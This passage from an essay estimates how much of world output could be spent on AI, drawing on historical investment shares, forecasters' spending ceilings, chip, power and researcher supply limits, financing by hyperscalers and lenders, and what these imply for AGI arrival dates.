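| Railways | 2.4% | average, 1865–1890 |
| Housing | 6.6% | peak, 2005 |
| Second World War | more than a third | 1944 |

The averages come from the March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper. An average over 25 years hides the peaks, which matter more for estimating a ceiling on AI's share. Telecoms investment averaged 0.8% of GDP but reached 1.2% in 2000, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok 2026). The housing data come from the same source. Goldman Sachs puts the peaks of earlier technology buildouts at 2–5% of GDP.

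The Manhattan Project and Apollo are the usual comparisons for a crash programme to build AGI. Deborah Stine's 2009 comparison for the Congressional Research Service put each project's peak spending at 0.4% of GDP. The projects are weak evidence for a ceiling, because each got roughly what it needed and nobody tested how much more the country would have paid. By Goldman's count, AI investment in the US is already more than four times either project's peak share of GDP. The two projects do show that a government will pay for a single technical goal years before it knows whether the work will succeed.

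Railways are a better guide to what private investors will support. For decades, investors funded a new network with uncertain returns, spending about three times the share of GDP that AI now takes worldwide. But a railway line can last for generations, while Google expects its servers to last six years. If a country stopped buying AI chips, much of its computing power would wear out or become obsolete within a decade, so investors have to keep buying hardware to maintain a given stock.

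Telecoms investment collapsed after 2000, which shows that the share can also fall. Slok says the collapse tipped the US into a mild recession. Housing investment reached a higher share of GDP, 6.6%, but houses are a familiar product with millions of separate buyers, and lenders could use each house as security for its own loan.

War production is the only item in the table that goes beyond 10%. US defence spending rose from under 2% of GDP in 1940 to more than a third in 1944, so a rich country can redirect a large part of its economy within about four years. The government did this with rationing, price controls and heavy borrowing, and most of the public accepted it because the country was at war. It bought many things that existing factories could make after some retooling, such as tanks and aircraft engines from car plants. Advanced chips need their own specialised plants, so a government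 might mobilise the money for AI faster than it could turn the money into computing power.

These are all shares of one country's output, which makes them hard to apply to the world. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so if it alone paid for an AI programme costing 10% of world output, it would spend about 40% of its GDP, roughly the scale of the war effort. Setting a ceiling of 10% for the world therefore means assuming that either many countries take part or one country spends at wartime levels.

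### The ceilings forecasters chose

The best-known spending rule comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors. Bio Anchors estimates when someone could afford the computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the relevant quantity is the cost of the largest single training run.

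Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains Cotra's reasoning. The rule starts with a $1 billion run in 2025. The leading technology companies then had $50–100 billion each in cash and market values about ten times as high, and Cotra thought they could borrow up to half their market value. Their share of the economy would also grow if AI kept improving. So by 2040, a company might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to build transformative AI. The project would cost two to ten times as much as the final training run, which leaves about $100 billion for the run.

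Growth from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling about every 2.3 years. Hadshar reports a doubling time of 2 years in the argument for 2025–2040, and 2.5 years in Cotra's model for 2025 onwards. The largest run in 2040 would cost $181 billion if spending doubled every 2 years and $64 billion if it doubled every 2.5 years.

After that, the doubling time lengthens until spending on the run reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest national economy. Spending then grows only as fast as that economy, at about 3% a year. If the doubling time stayed constant, spending would reach the 1% limit around 2043 with a doubling time of 2 years and around 2048 with one of 2.5 years.

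Cotra based the 1% figure on the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Both peaked at only 0.4% of GDP, but that is spending per year, while the 1% covers the total cost of a training run. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in total, just under 1% of US GDP in 1945, which fits the 1% figure well. There is also a case for using one country's GDP instead of the world's, because people coordinate much better within a country than across all countries, and nearly every precedent is national.

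Davidson's limits are 10% of world output for compute as a whole and about 1% for the largest training run. Ege Erdil, a forecaster who worked at Epoch AI, has suggested 10% to 20% of world output for everything that goes into improving AI. In 2026 dollars, the four limits look like this:

| Limit | What it covers | Amount at 2026 output | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 1% of US GDP | Largest training run | $0.32 trillion | 0.25% |
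| Davidson, 1% of world output | Largest training run | $1.3 trillion | 1% |
| Davidson, 10% of world output | All compute | $13 trillion | 10% |
| Erdil, 10–20% of world output | All improvement of AI | $13–26 trillion | 10–20% |

Cotra's 1% and Davidson's 1% refer to the same kind of spending, but Davidson's is four times larger because it is a share of the world economy, while Cotra's is a share of the US economy. Davidson's 10% is 40 times Cotra's 1% in dollars, but the two are compatible because a world that spent 10% of its output on compute could easily spend only a fortieth of that on its largest run. Erdil's range starts at 10%, Davidson's limit on compute, but it also covers researchers, experiments and other costs. Davidson's limit allows for computers that serve customers, which may not improve AI at all.

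Erdil's limit is the closest match for the question of how much of the economy could go into improving AI after AGI arrives. Cotra's rule is more relevant to when AGI arrives, and using its 1% of US GDP in f × Y(T) would treat the price of a single training run as the budget for all AI progress.

### How far there is to go

World spending on AI could grow about 13-fold before it reached 10% of output. Spending on the largest training run could grow much more. The most expensive run with a published estimate is the one for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, which Epoch AI estimates cost about $490 million in *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*. Cotra's limit is about 650 times that, and Davidson's is about 2,600 times.

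Most of the second increase, a factor of 2,600, would have to come from putting a far larger share of spending into one training run. A $490 million run is about one two-thousandth of the $1 trillion the world is investing in AI in 2026. Under Davidson's limits, the largest run could take a tenth of all spending on compute. Total spending would grow 13-fold, and the larger share would account for the remaining factor of 200.

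It isn't obvious that anyone will want to spend a large share of world output on a single training run. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments and other development work took the rest. OpenAI also used less computation for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though its research computing budget was rising.

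Whether 10% or 20% is a sensible limit for total spending depends partly on what AI would be worth. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates, using Davidson's growth model, that unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same. Even with that bottleneck, the rise would add more than $380 trillion a year to an economy of today's size, far more than spending 20% of output on AI would cost.

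Finding the resources before the gain arrives is harder. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output in everything, including homes, roads, factories and power stations. Unless people consumed less, AI at 10% of output would take two-fifths of that investment, and AI at 20% would take four-fifths. Economic growth can reduce how much other spending has to fall. If the economy grew 3% a year, raising the AI share from 0.8% to 20% would absorb all growth for about seven years. If AI had already raised growth to 20% a year, a little over one year of growth would be enough.

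A ceiling of 20% of world output is therefore much more plausible after AI has sped up the economy than before. If AGI arrives while the economy is still growing at 3% a year, as in *AI 2027*, even 10% seems high for the first few years.

### Forecasts of training costs, and what happened

Cotra's near-term numbers have had a partial test. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. One question was how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median was $35 million for 2024 and about $300 million for 2050, which implies that the cost would double every 8.4 years.

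| | Cost of the largest run | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | $1 billion in 2025 | 2–2.5 years from 2025 |
| Tournament superforecasters | $35 million in 2024 | 8.4 years, 2024–2050 |
| Epoch AI's estimates of actual costs | $490 million in 2025 | about 1 year, 2023–2026 |

The last doubling time is rough. It comes from Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart of Epoch AI's data showing that the record cost has grown about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

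Cotra's forecast for 2025 was about twice the actual figure. The tournament's forecast, extended by a year at its own growth rate, was about a thirteenth of the actual figure. Grok 4 cost more in 2025 than the superforecasters expected any run to cost in 2050. The superforecasters had the advantage of forecasting two years after Cotra, for a date one year nearer. The tournament's experts did better, and their forecasts tended to be closer to Cotra's by about a factor of ten.

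Many of the tournament's forecasters multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. They argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. Cotra instead estimated spending from what companies could afford and how strong their incentive would be. Cotra's method did much better, but this is only one case, and the method could just as easily overestimate spending if companies could afford huge training runs but saw no reason to do them.

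Some of the tournament's arguments have held up better than its numbers. One was that single experiments might stay small even if total spending on computing rose drastically, because AI systems would become more modular. Total spending has grown to about 2,000 times the cost of the largest known run, though the reason given may have been wrong. Cotra also became less confident in 2022, after technology shares fell sharply, that anyone would do a $1 billion run by 2025. That looks right so far, since the most expensive run on Poleg's chart in July 2026 still cost hundreds of millions of dollars. However, companies publish little about their training costs, and Cotra expected the most expensive runs to be unreleased.

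Cotra was clearly too cautious about how much companies would be willing to spend in total, forecasting that a company could put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI in 2040. Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capex in 2026, 14 years earlier. Most of that is for its cloud business, so it will pay for many projects and customers rather than the single giant effort Cotra had in mind.

### Who would pay

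Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for AI out of their own earnings, but according to Van Nieuwerburgh, the capex of the five largest will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion for the four companies in Fitzgerald's count. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. So the richest companies in the world are already close to the limit of what they can fund on their own, with less than 1% of world output going to AI.

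AI's own revenue could raise that limit. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year on servers that last six years. Each dollar invested must then earn about 23 cents a year after electricity and staff costs. Goldman expects total AI investment since 2022 to reach $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, so AI would have to earn very roughly $410 billion a year to repay it (somewhat less, because buildings last longer than servers). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year, and it has been growing extremely fast.

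By the same arithmetic, if yearly spending on servers stayed at a ceiling of 10% of world output, AI would have to earn about 14% of world output to give investors their 10% return. At today's output that is nearly $18 trillion a year, more than a quarter of what all the world's workers earn. AGI that had spread through the economy could plausibly earn that much, but AI that only helped people work a little faster probably couldn't. Without that revenue, a 10% share would require investors willing to pay years in advance or a funder that didn't need a profit.

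Capital markets are already paying in advance on a smaller scale. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that hyperscalers' extra computing needs will take $2.9 trillion of investment over 2025–2028, more than half of it from outside investors. About $800 billion would be private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or bond markets. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit ratings, so they mostly get computing through the hyperscalers, and lenders rely on the hyperscalers' promises to pay.

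This arrangement can provide much more money than the companies earn each year. Klein puts the combined market value of six listed hyperscalers at about $13.6 trillion, so in principle they could raise very large sums by selling shares or borrowing. But 10% of world output is $13 trillion a year, and nobody could sell or borrow against the entire value of those companies every year. Chips are also poor security for loans, because a better chip can make them obsolete in a few years. If lenders began to doubt that AI would earn enough, funding could disappear quickly, as it did for telecoms.

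States can spend without expecting a profit, and they can tax, borrow and ration on a scale that companies can't. In the 19th century, the US gave railway companies land grants and long-term loans, which Brookings compares with an OpenAI executive's suggestion of a government guarantee for AI infrastructure. The suggestion drew immediate criticism, and OpenAI clarified it. A loan guarantee would be a small step compared with a wartime budget. A government would be more likely to spend on a wartime scale if it believed that a rival was about to get AGI first.

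How fast these payers could act matters most if AGI comes soon. At Goldman's projected share of 1.4% and world output of $136 trillion, the world would invest about $1.9 trillion in AI in 2028. Reaching 10% would require almost $12 trillion more a year. Even at the pace of American rearmament in the 1940s, that increase would take a couple of years. If AI went from automated coding to superintelligence in about one year, most of the money would arrive too late to affect that transition.

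## What the money can buy: chips, power and researchers

The budget f × Y(T) is a sum of money, but improving AI takes chips, electricity and people's work. Suppliers can expand to match spending that climbs slowly, but if spending jumps, buyers compete for nearly the same supply and much of the extra money goes on higher prices. A chip factory takes years to build and an engineer takes years to train, so ten times the spending doesn't quickly buy ten times the resources.

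Erdil attributes the ceiling of 10–20% of world output to a limited supply of inputs rather than an unwillingness to spend. If society tried to spend its whole output on improving AI, Erdil argues, input prices would rise and buyers would get far less than the size of the budget suggests, because extra spending can't remove a physical shortage in the short run.

Suppose the world goes from spending $1 trillion a year on AI to spending $10 trillion, and suppliers provide three times as much as before. Prices would rise by a factor of 10 / 3, or about 3.3. The new supply would have cost $3 trillion at the old prices, so the other $7 trillion only pays for higher prices. That $7 trillion becomes income for chipmakers, power companies and engineers, some of whom will use it to expand. In an economy of $128 trillion, AI spending would be 7.8% of output, but the resources going to AI would be worth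 only 2.3% of output at the old prices.

### How fast chip output could grow

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson tries to estimate how long supply would take to triple. He assumes that governments and large companies will at some point realize that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output. After that, he expects the world's compute to depend on how fast companies can design and make chips, and hardly at all on willingness to pay. He therefore estimates growth in the number of chips and ignores any rise in the price of a given chip. His figure is thus an estimate of real resources, which is the kind needed given the price argument.

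Davidson admits that the evidence is only weakly relevant. He uses four comparisons:

| Comparison | Growth rate | Range Davidson takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the whole semiconductor industry | 6% (2012–2020), 18% (2018–2020) | 5–20% |
| Revenue of the chipmaker TSMC | 14% (2011–2021), 29% (2019–2021) | 15–30% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a chip factory (2–5 years) | 14–35% | 10–25% |

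His central figure of about 22% is the average of the midpoints of the last three ranges. He would be surprised by anything under 10% or over 40%. These are continuous growth rates, so 22% means growth of about 25% over a year. At that pace, output doubles in a little over three years and grows tenfold in ten and a half.

The industry's total revenue is a poor guide, and Davidson leaves it out of the average. Demand limited that revenue, and the 18% figure covers only two years, which may have been a temporary spike.

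TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) is a more useful case. It makes nearly all the leading AI chips, for designers such as Nvidia. Weak demand held it back less because it could win customers from rivals. But it could also hire rivals' experts, which a whole industry can't do. TSMC's workforce grew only about 8% a year, so Davidson doubts that its output could grow 30% a year for long.

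Wartime munitions are the one case in which governments pushed output as hard as they could. US munitions output grew by as much as 80%, from a low base. Davidson notes that refitting existing factories, which helped so much in the war, won't work for the most advanced chips. But chipmakers can convert the production lines that serve phones and PCs. For the first few years, munitions are therefore a better analogy for chips than they first appear, until all those lines have been converted.

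The factory comparison seems the weakest of the three in the average. Davidson assumes that the number of factories can double in the time it takes to build one, reasoning that expertise from each existing factory could help build a new one. He calls this aggressive. But a company can build several factories at once if it has the machines and trained staff, so construction time delays growth but doesn't set its rate. After a sudden rise in demand, new factories add nothing for two years or more, and then a lot of capacity may open at once. A steady 22% growth rate probably overstates what new factories can add at first and may understate it later.

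### Chip supply in the AI boom

Spending on AI chips has since risen fast enough to partly test these numbers. TSMC forecasts that its 2026 sales will grow 44% in dollar terms, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). That is equivalent to a continuous growth rate of about 36%, the measure Davidson uses, which is above his range for TSMC and close to the 40% that would have surprised him.

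Some of that growth may come from higher prices. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that revenue grew 50.9% in Taiwan dollars in the same quarter. Profits can grow faster than sales when a factory runs closer to full capacity, but also when customers pay more for the same work.

Computing power has grown much faster than TSMC's sales. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Better chips explain much of the difference. By Epoch AI's figures, spending on AI chips rose 63% after inflation, from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025, and each dollar bought 91% more performance. Buyers therefore got about 3.1 times as much computing power, and better chips account for slightly more than half of that growth.

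Even 63% is far above the 25% a year that Davidson's central figure implies. Growth this fast was possible partly because AI chips were a small part of a large industry whose other customers AI companies could outbid. Davidson had expected something like this. The market for AI chips was already growing about 30% a year when he wrote, but he set that figure aside because AI chips were probably displacing other chips.

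An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind that feeds them data. Advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI found that the four largest US designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The extra supply came from different places:

| Input | Recent growth | Where the growth came from |
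|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | From about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025 | Mostly new capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | Market of $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025 | Largely lines that could have made ordinary memory, plus supply that China could no longer buy |
| Advanced logic | AI's share still only 11–12% in 2024 and 2025 | Spare capacity, and slots won from other customers |
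| Data centres | Record power capacity at one site doubling every 10 months since mid-2024 | New construction |

Chip packaging, one stage of production, grew nearly fivefold in two years. AI chips already used most of the packaging supply, so AI had less to take from other users than it did with any other input.

Memory makers mostly shifted existing capacity from phones and PCs to AI. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Each gigabyte gained for AI therefore means three or four fewer for phones and PCs. Some memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and analysts expected the smartphone market to shrink by 13% in 2026.

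AI now has less room to grow by taking chip capacity from other products. AI chips used 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, so in principle they could have used eight times as many without any new factory. According to CNAS, AI already accounts for most demand for DRAM, the class of memory chips that includes both ordinary and high-bandwidth memory, so it couldn't double its supply even by taking all the rest. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were about 70% busy in early 2025 and have been close to 100% since late that year. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 21%. High-performance computing includes more than AI, but it would grow by only about half if it took over everything TSMC makes.

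### When money doesn't buy chips

The boom did not make computing much more expensive, so the price argument is incomplete. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sevenfold from the first quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2024, yet Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar still improved by 6% a year. The usual improvement is about 32% a year, so buyers got roughly a quarter less for each dollar than they would have if the trend had continued. Even that shortfall may be due to a lull between chip generations, and performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year once a new generation arrived.

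So purchase prices rose much less than the simple argument implies. The shortage is easier to see in rental prices. Nvidia's H100 chip dates from 2022 and should have become cheaper to rent as newer chips appeared, but CNAS found that by spring 2026 renting one cost more than it had several years earlier.

Chipmakers also ration by queue, so customers willing to spend more can still have to wait for delivery. TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at a lower price, and reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more. In November 2025 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand for advanced chips was about three times what the company could make. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because of a shortage of chip packaging.

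The queue exists partly because TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off a surge in demand. CNAS traces this caution to earlier busts. During the pandemic, customers ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting them, and makers that expanded to meet those orders lost heavily. The number of significant memory producers has fallen from over 20 in the 1990s to three main ones now. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about AI demand.

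Chipmakers have been cautious about expanding, and that caution is easier to overcome than physical limits. They might build far more aggressively if AGI arrived or a government guaranteed to buy their output. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The recent growth rates therefore come from companies that were holding back, which suggests 22% is too low for a world that tries hard to expand production. But the industry also had spare capacity and other customers' capacity to draw on, which is a reason to think those rates couldn't last.

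TSMC is building more factories, but they will take time to start production. It has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a report on the company's October call with investors. They include an additional factory for 3-nanometre chips, announced on the call, which should start mass production in the first half of 2028. A second factory in Arizona, where the building is finished and machines are being installed, should start in the third quarter of 2027. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that TSMC expects to double its output of 2-nanometre chips in 2027, and that Wei couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

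### Power and buildings

Data centres go up faster than chip factories. The largest take under two years from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, before chips replaced it in 2026. The bottleneck could easily move back to power, since production grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input.

A tenfold jump would be very hard to power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts AI data centres at tens of gigawatts in late 2025. It also finds that the electricity used per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat, because the energy and the money needed for a given amount of computing have fallen at about the same rate. Ten times the chips at constant prices would therefore need about ten times the power. If AI uses 30 gigawatts, a tenfold increase would bring it to 300 gigawatts, or 11%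 of the world's average electricity demand.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers more gradual growth, with installed chip capacity rising 2.3-fold a year. It projects that the largest training run will use about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the biggest power plants produce. Developers could meet this demand by spreading a run across several sites, or by adding off-grid power from gas generators or solar panels with batteries. Epoch thinks growth can continue to 2030. The most likely reasons it gives for a departure from this trend are shortages of chips or energy, investors losing confidence, tight regulation, and AI automating research, which could speed up growth. Gradual growth is much easier to supply than a sudden jump of the same size, because builders can order equipment years ahead.

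### A year's spending and the stock of chips

A year's spending buys that year's chips, but AI runs on the whole stock of chips still in service, which can grow at a very different rate from yearly output. If output grows at a constant rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, but when output growth speeds up, the stock's growth takes time to catch up. Davidson's full model includes this lag, which makes takeoff slightly slower.

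How long the stock of chips lags behind production depends on how old the existing chips are. If output is steady and chips last six years, the stock equals six years of production. If output then rose tenfold, the stock would be 2.5 times as large after one year, 5.5 times after three years, and ten times only after six.

In a boom the stock of chips is much younger. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old. Producing ten times the 2025 output in the following year would have made the stock almost eight times as large. Nobody could have produced that much, but the example shows why an AGI that arrives during a boom can benefit from new chips sooner than one that arrives after decades of steady production.

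The existing stock of chips largely determines how much AI can run in the first months after AGI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s around the start of 2026. On Davidson's rough assumptions, about three H100s do as much computation as one person's brain, so the whole stock could run about five million AGIs at once. Spending ten times as much on chips in the month AGI arrived would hardly change that number for a year.

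Developers could repurpose existing chips much sooner. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs use about 2.5% of installed capacity while they are running. Davidson thinks a single run could realistically use 30% of the world's compute for four months, 12 times that share. For one urgent project, taking over existing chips would provide far more compute in the first year than buying new ones, but everyone else using those chips would lose access to them.

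### Why researchers are a separate limit

More money can't quickly produce more experienced AI researchers or chip engineers. If companies compete for the same few thousand specialists, salaries rise and the amount of research hardly changes. Davidson estimates that after the wake-up, real spending on hardware research could eventually grow 17% a year, up from about 4–5% in the recent past, and spending on AI software research could grow 25% a year.

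These estimates also come from loose comparisons. US defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. Nvidia's research budget grew 19% a year from 2016 to 2021, while TSMC's grew only 4–5%. The number of papers on COVID-19 rose almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020, so scientists can switch fields quickly when they have a reason to. Davidson doubts that the newcomers were nearly as useful as the experts already there. As with chips, the fast growth came from taking people away from other work.

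Research also produces results gradually, because it builds on earlier research. In Davidson's model of hardware, computing per dollar doubles about 5.2 times each time the total amount of research done so far doubles. A sudden rise in this year's research budget adds only a little to that total. He therefore expects computing per dollar to keep doubling about every three years at first, and to approach a doubling every nine months only after many years of faster growth in research.

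Staff can hold up production even when they are a small part of its cost. One reader objected to Erdil that labour is only 20–30% of the cost of a modern chip factory. Erdil replied with a standard formula in economics:

output = L^α × K^(1 − α)

L is labour, K is capital such as machines, and α is a constant. In this formula, labour's share of costs equals α, about 0.25 here, however scarce workers are. If the number of machines grows while the number of workers stays fixed, each new machine adds less output than the last, but labour still makes up a quarter of costs. A low wage bill therefore doesn't show that workers are easy to find.

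AGI would loosen this limit, because the number of researchers would then depend partly on the number of chips. People would still have to lay cables and install machines until robots were built to do it.

### Turning a rise in the share into real resources

The estimates above give a rough rule for a sudden rise in the AI share. Let k be the factor by which spending rises and t the number of years since it rose. If chips are the slowest input and chipmakers are already working at full capacity, then:

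increase in yearly supply ≈ the smaller of k and e^(0.22t)

Here 0.22 is Davidson's central growth rate. The table applies the rule to a tenfold rise in spending, and the range uses his limits of 10% and 40%. The figures for chips in use assume that each chip lasts six years and that output grew 3% a year before the rise.

| Years after the rise | Yearly chip output | Range | Chips in use | Price of a given chip, if buyers spend all the money |
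|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 times | 1.1–1.5 | 1.1 times | 8 times |
| 3 | 1.9 times | 1.3–3.3 | 1.4 times | 5 times |
| 10 | 9 times | 2.7–10 | 6 times | 1.1 times |

Suppliers can meet a smaller rise in spending more easily. Under the rule, if spending only doubles, yearly output rises by the full amount needed after a little over three years.

The boom suggests using the upper part of the range when chipmakers have spare lines or new factories about to open, and the central figure otherwise. The first-year number depends almost entirely on what companies started building two or three years earlier. The ten-year number is much less certain, because a decade of AGI would probably change how people design and build factories. None of the numbers include improvements in chip quality, since most of those would have come without the rise in spending. (Epoch's GATE model deals with the same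 difficulty by charging investors extra for investing quickly.)

Goldman forecasts AI investment of about $1.9 trillion a year in 2028. If AGI arrives that year and spending immediately rises tenfold to $19 trillion, or 14% of world output, then a year later the money would buy what $2.4 trillion would have bought before the increase. After three years it would buy what $3.7 trillion would have bought, and after ten years, what $17 trillion would have bought.

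This makes Erdil's 10–20% look too high for the first few years, even though Erdil chose that range to allow for rising prices. If AI takes 0.8% of output when AGI arrives, the real resources going to AI would take more than 11 years to reach 10% of output at Davidson's central rate. They could be that large immediately only if AI's share was already close to 10% before AGI.

The early budget therefore depends mostly on how much the world was spending on AI just before AGI, which could differ greatly between arrival dates. At 3% growth, world output would reach $350 trillion in 2060, almost three times its 2026 level. If governments had limited AI investment to 0.2% of output, chipmakers and their suppliers would be set up to provide about $0.7 trillion of it a year, less than the world is buying in 2026.

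## How the size of the economy affects the arrival date

Spending before AGI also helps determine when AGI arrives. Developers have improved AI largely by using more compute each year, and they got much of that compute by spending more. AI spending has recently grown by about 80% a year, while world output grows by about 3%. This gap can last only while AI takes a small share of output. Once that share reaches its ceiling, spending can grow only as fast as output, and compute grows more slowly.

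### Years until the ceiling

If AI spending grows at a yearly rate s and world output grows at g, the AI share grows by a factor of (1 + s) / (1 + g) each year. The time until it reaches the ceiling is:

years = ln(ceiling / current share) / [ln(1 + s) − ln(1 + g)]

Suppose AI spending is 1% of output and can rise to at most 10%. If spending grows 50% a year and output grows 3%, the share reaches its ceiling in ln 10 / (ln 1.5 − ln 1.03) = 2.30 / 0.376, or about six years.

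The actual share in 2026 is about 0.8%. The table starts from that share and uses three annual growth rates for spending: 40%, which is roughly what Goldman's forecast for 2026 to 2028 implies; 60%, which is TrendForce's forecast for 2027; and 80%, which is close to recent growth.

| Ceiling | Years at 40% growth | Years at 60% growth | Years at 80% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of output | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
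| 5% | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 8.2 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 10.5 | 7.3 | 5.8 |

If spending keeps growing at any of these rates, it reaches even the highest ceiling by about 2037. Doubling the ceiling from 10% to 20% adds only 1.6 years at 60% spending growth. Output growth matters even less at this stage. With a 10% ceiling and 60% spending growth, raising output growth from 2% to 4% changes the date by three months.

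Once spending reaches the ceiling, most of the growth in compute comes from chip improvements. If each dollar buys 32% more computing power every year, the usual rate, 60% annual spending growth multiplies the compute developers can buy by 2.1 a year. At the ceiling, the multiple falls to 1.36, so a tenfold increase takes seven and a half years instead of three.

The size of the economy mainly matters because it sets the ceiling in dollars. If the world economy were twice as large and AI spending were the same as now, spending could grow at 60% for another 1.6 years. The extra money would bring forward any level of compute that lies beyond the ceiling by about 2.3 years. That is a modest effect for an economy twice the size. (If chip factories can't keep up with the spending, compute slows down earlier and the effect is smaller still.)

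### The chance of AGI in each year

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how much compute AGI needs and gives a 15% chance to each tenfold increase from today's level. With 60% spending growth and a 10% ceiling, the forecaster's probability of AGI rises by about 5 percentage points a year until around 2032, and by 2 points a year after that. The median date is 2043, but it would be 2036 if spending could grow at 60% forever.

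If AGI still hasn't arrived when spending reaches the ceiling, the chance that it arrives in the next year also falls, from about 6% to under 3%.

Lifland's forecast from December 2025 also has a long tail of late dates. A slowdown in inputs is only one reason for the tail, but the AI Futures Project includes it in its model and expects limits on chips, investment, energy and recruitment. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher lists "assuming inputs keep scaling at the same rate" among 14 common mistakes.

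### Todd's case for AGI by 2030

Benjamin Todd argued in 2025 that AGI would either arrive by about 2030 or probably take much longer. He thought the largest technology companies could afford a $10 billion training run by 2028. Another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which he compared to the Apollo programme. A further tenfold increase would cost trillions, so AI would have to be a top military priority or already be earning trillions.

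Physical limits came at about the same point. AI chips were on course to use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would use at least 40%. TSMC could comfortably make five times as many AI chips, but making fifty times as many would be extremely difficult. The research workforce also had to keep growing, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

Todd concluded that growth in compute would probably slow between 2028 and 2032. Progress in algorithms would slow too, since researchers would have less new compute for experiments. If AI couldn't contribute substantially to AI research by then, it would be much less likely to become able to in any given year after that. Todd thought AI was about as likely as not to reach that point in time, although this estimate moved between 30% and 80% from day to day.

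AI revenue has grown at least as fast as Todd expected. In early 2025, revenue from the leading models was a little over $10 billion a year and had been more than quadrupling annually. Fourfold annual growth would have brought it to about $80 billion 18 months later. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue in August 2026 at over $40 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to $68 billion at an annual rate. One reader had objected to Todd that Anthropic's 2027 revenue forecast of $34.5 billion was far too low for a world on the verge of AGI, but Anthropic's annualized revenue was already about twice that in 2026.

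Lenders have also been willing to finance computing capacity before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing capacity for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan for that capacity. Suppliers guaranteed much of this debt. Broadcom backed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion that investors committed for chips, but investors provided the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing, at 8.5% interest. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' compute.

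Chips now look more likely than money to cause the slowdown. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin expects AI to absorb a huge fraction of the world's chip and memory production by 2030. AI could then take little more capacity from phones and other products, and the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. Wiblin moved his AGI forecast about a year earlier during 2026, but he still sees a real chance that AGI won't arrive until the mid-2030s. So Todd's window of 2028–2032 seems about right, even though the money has come more easily than the argument assumed.

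### Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

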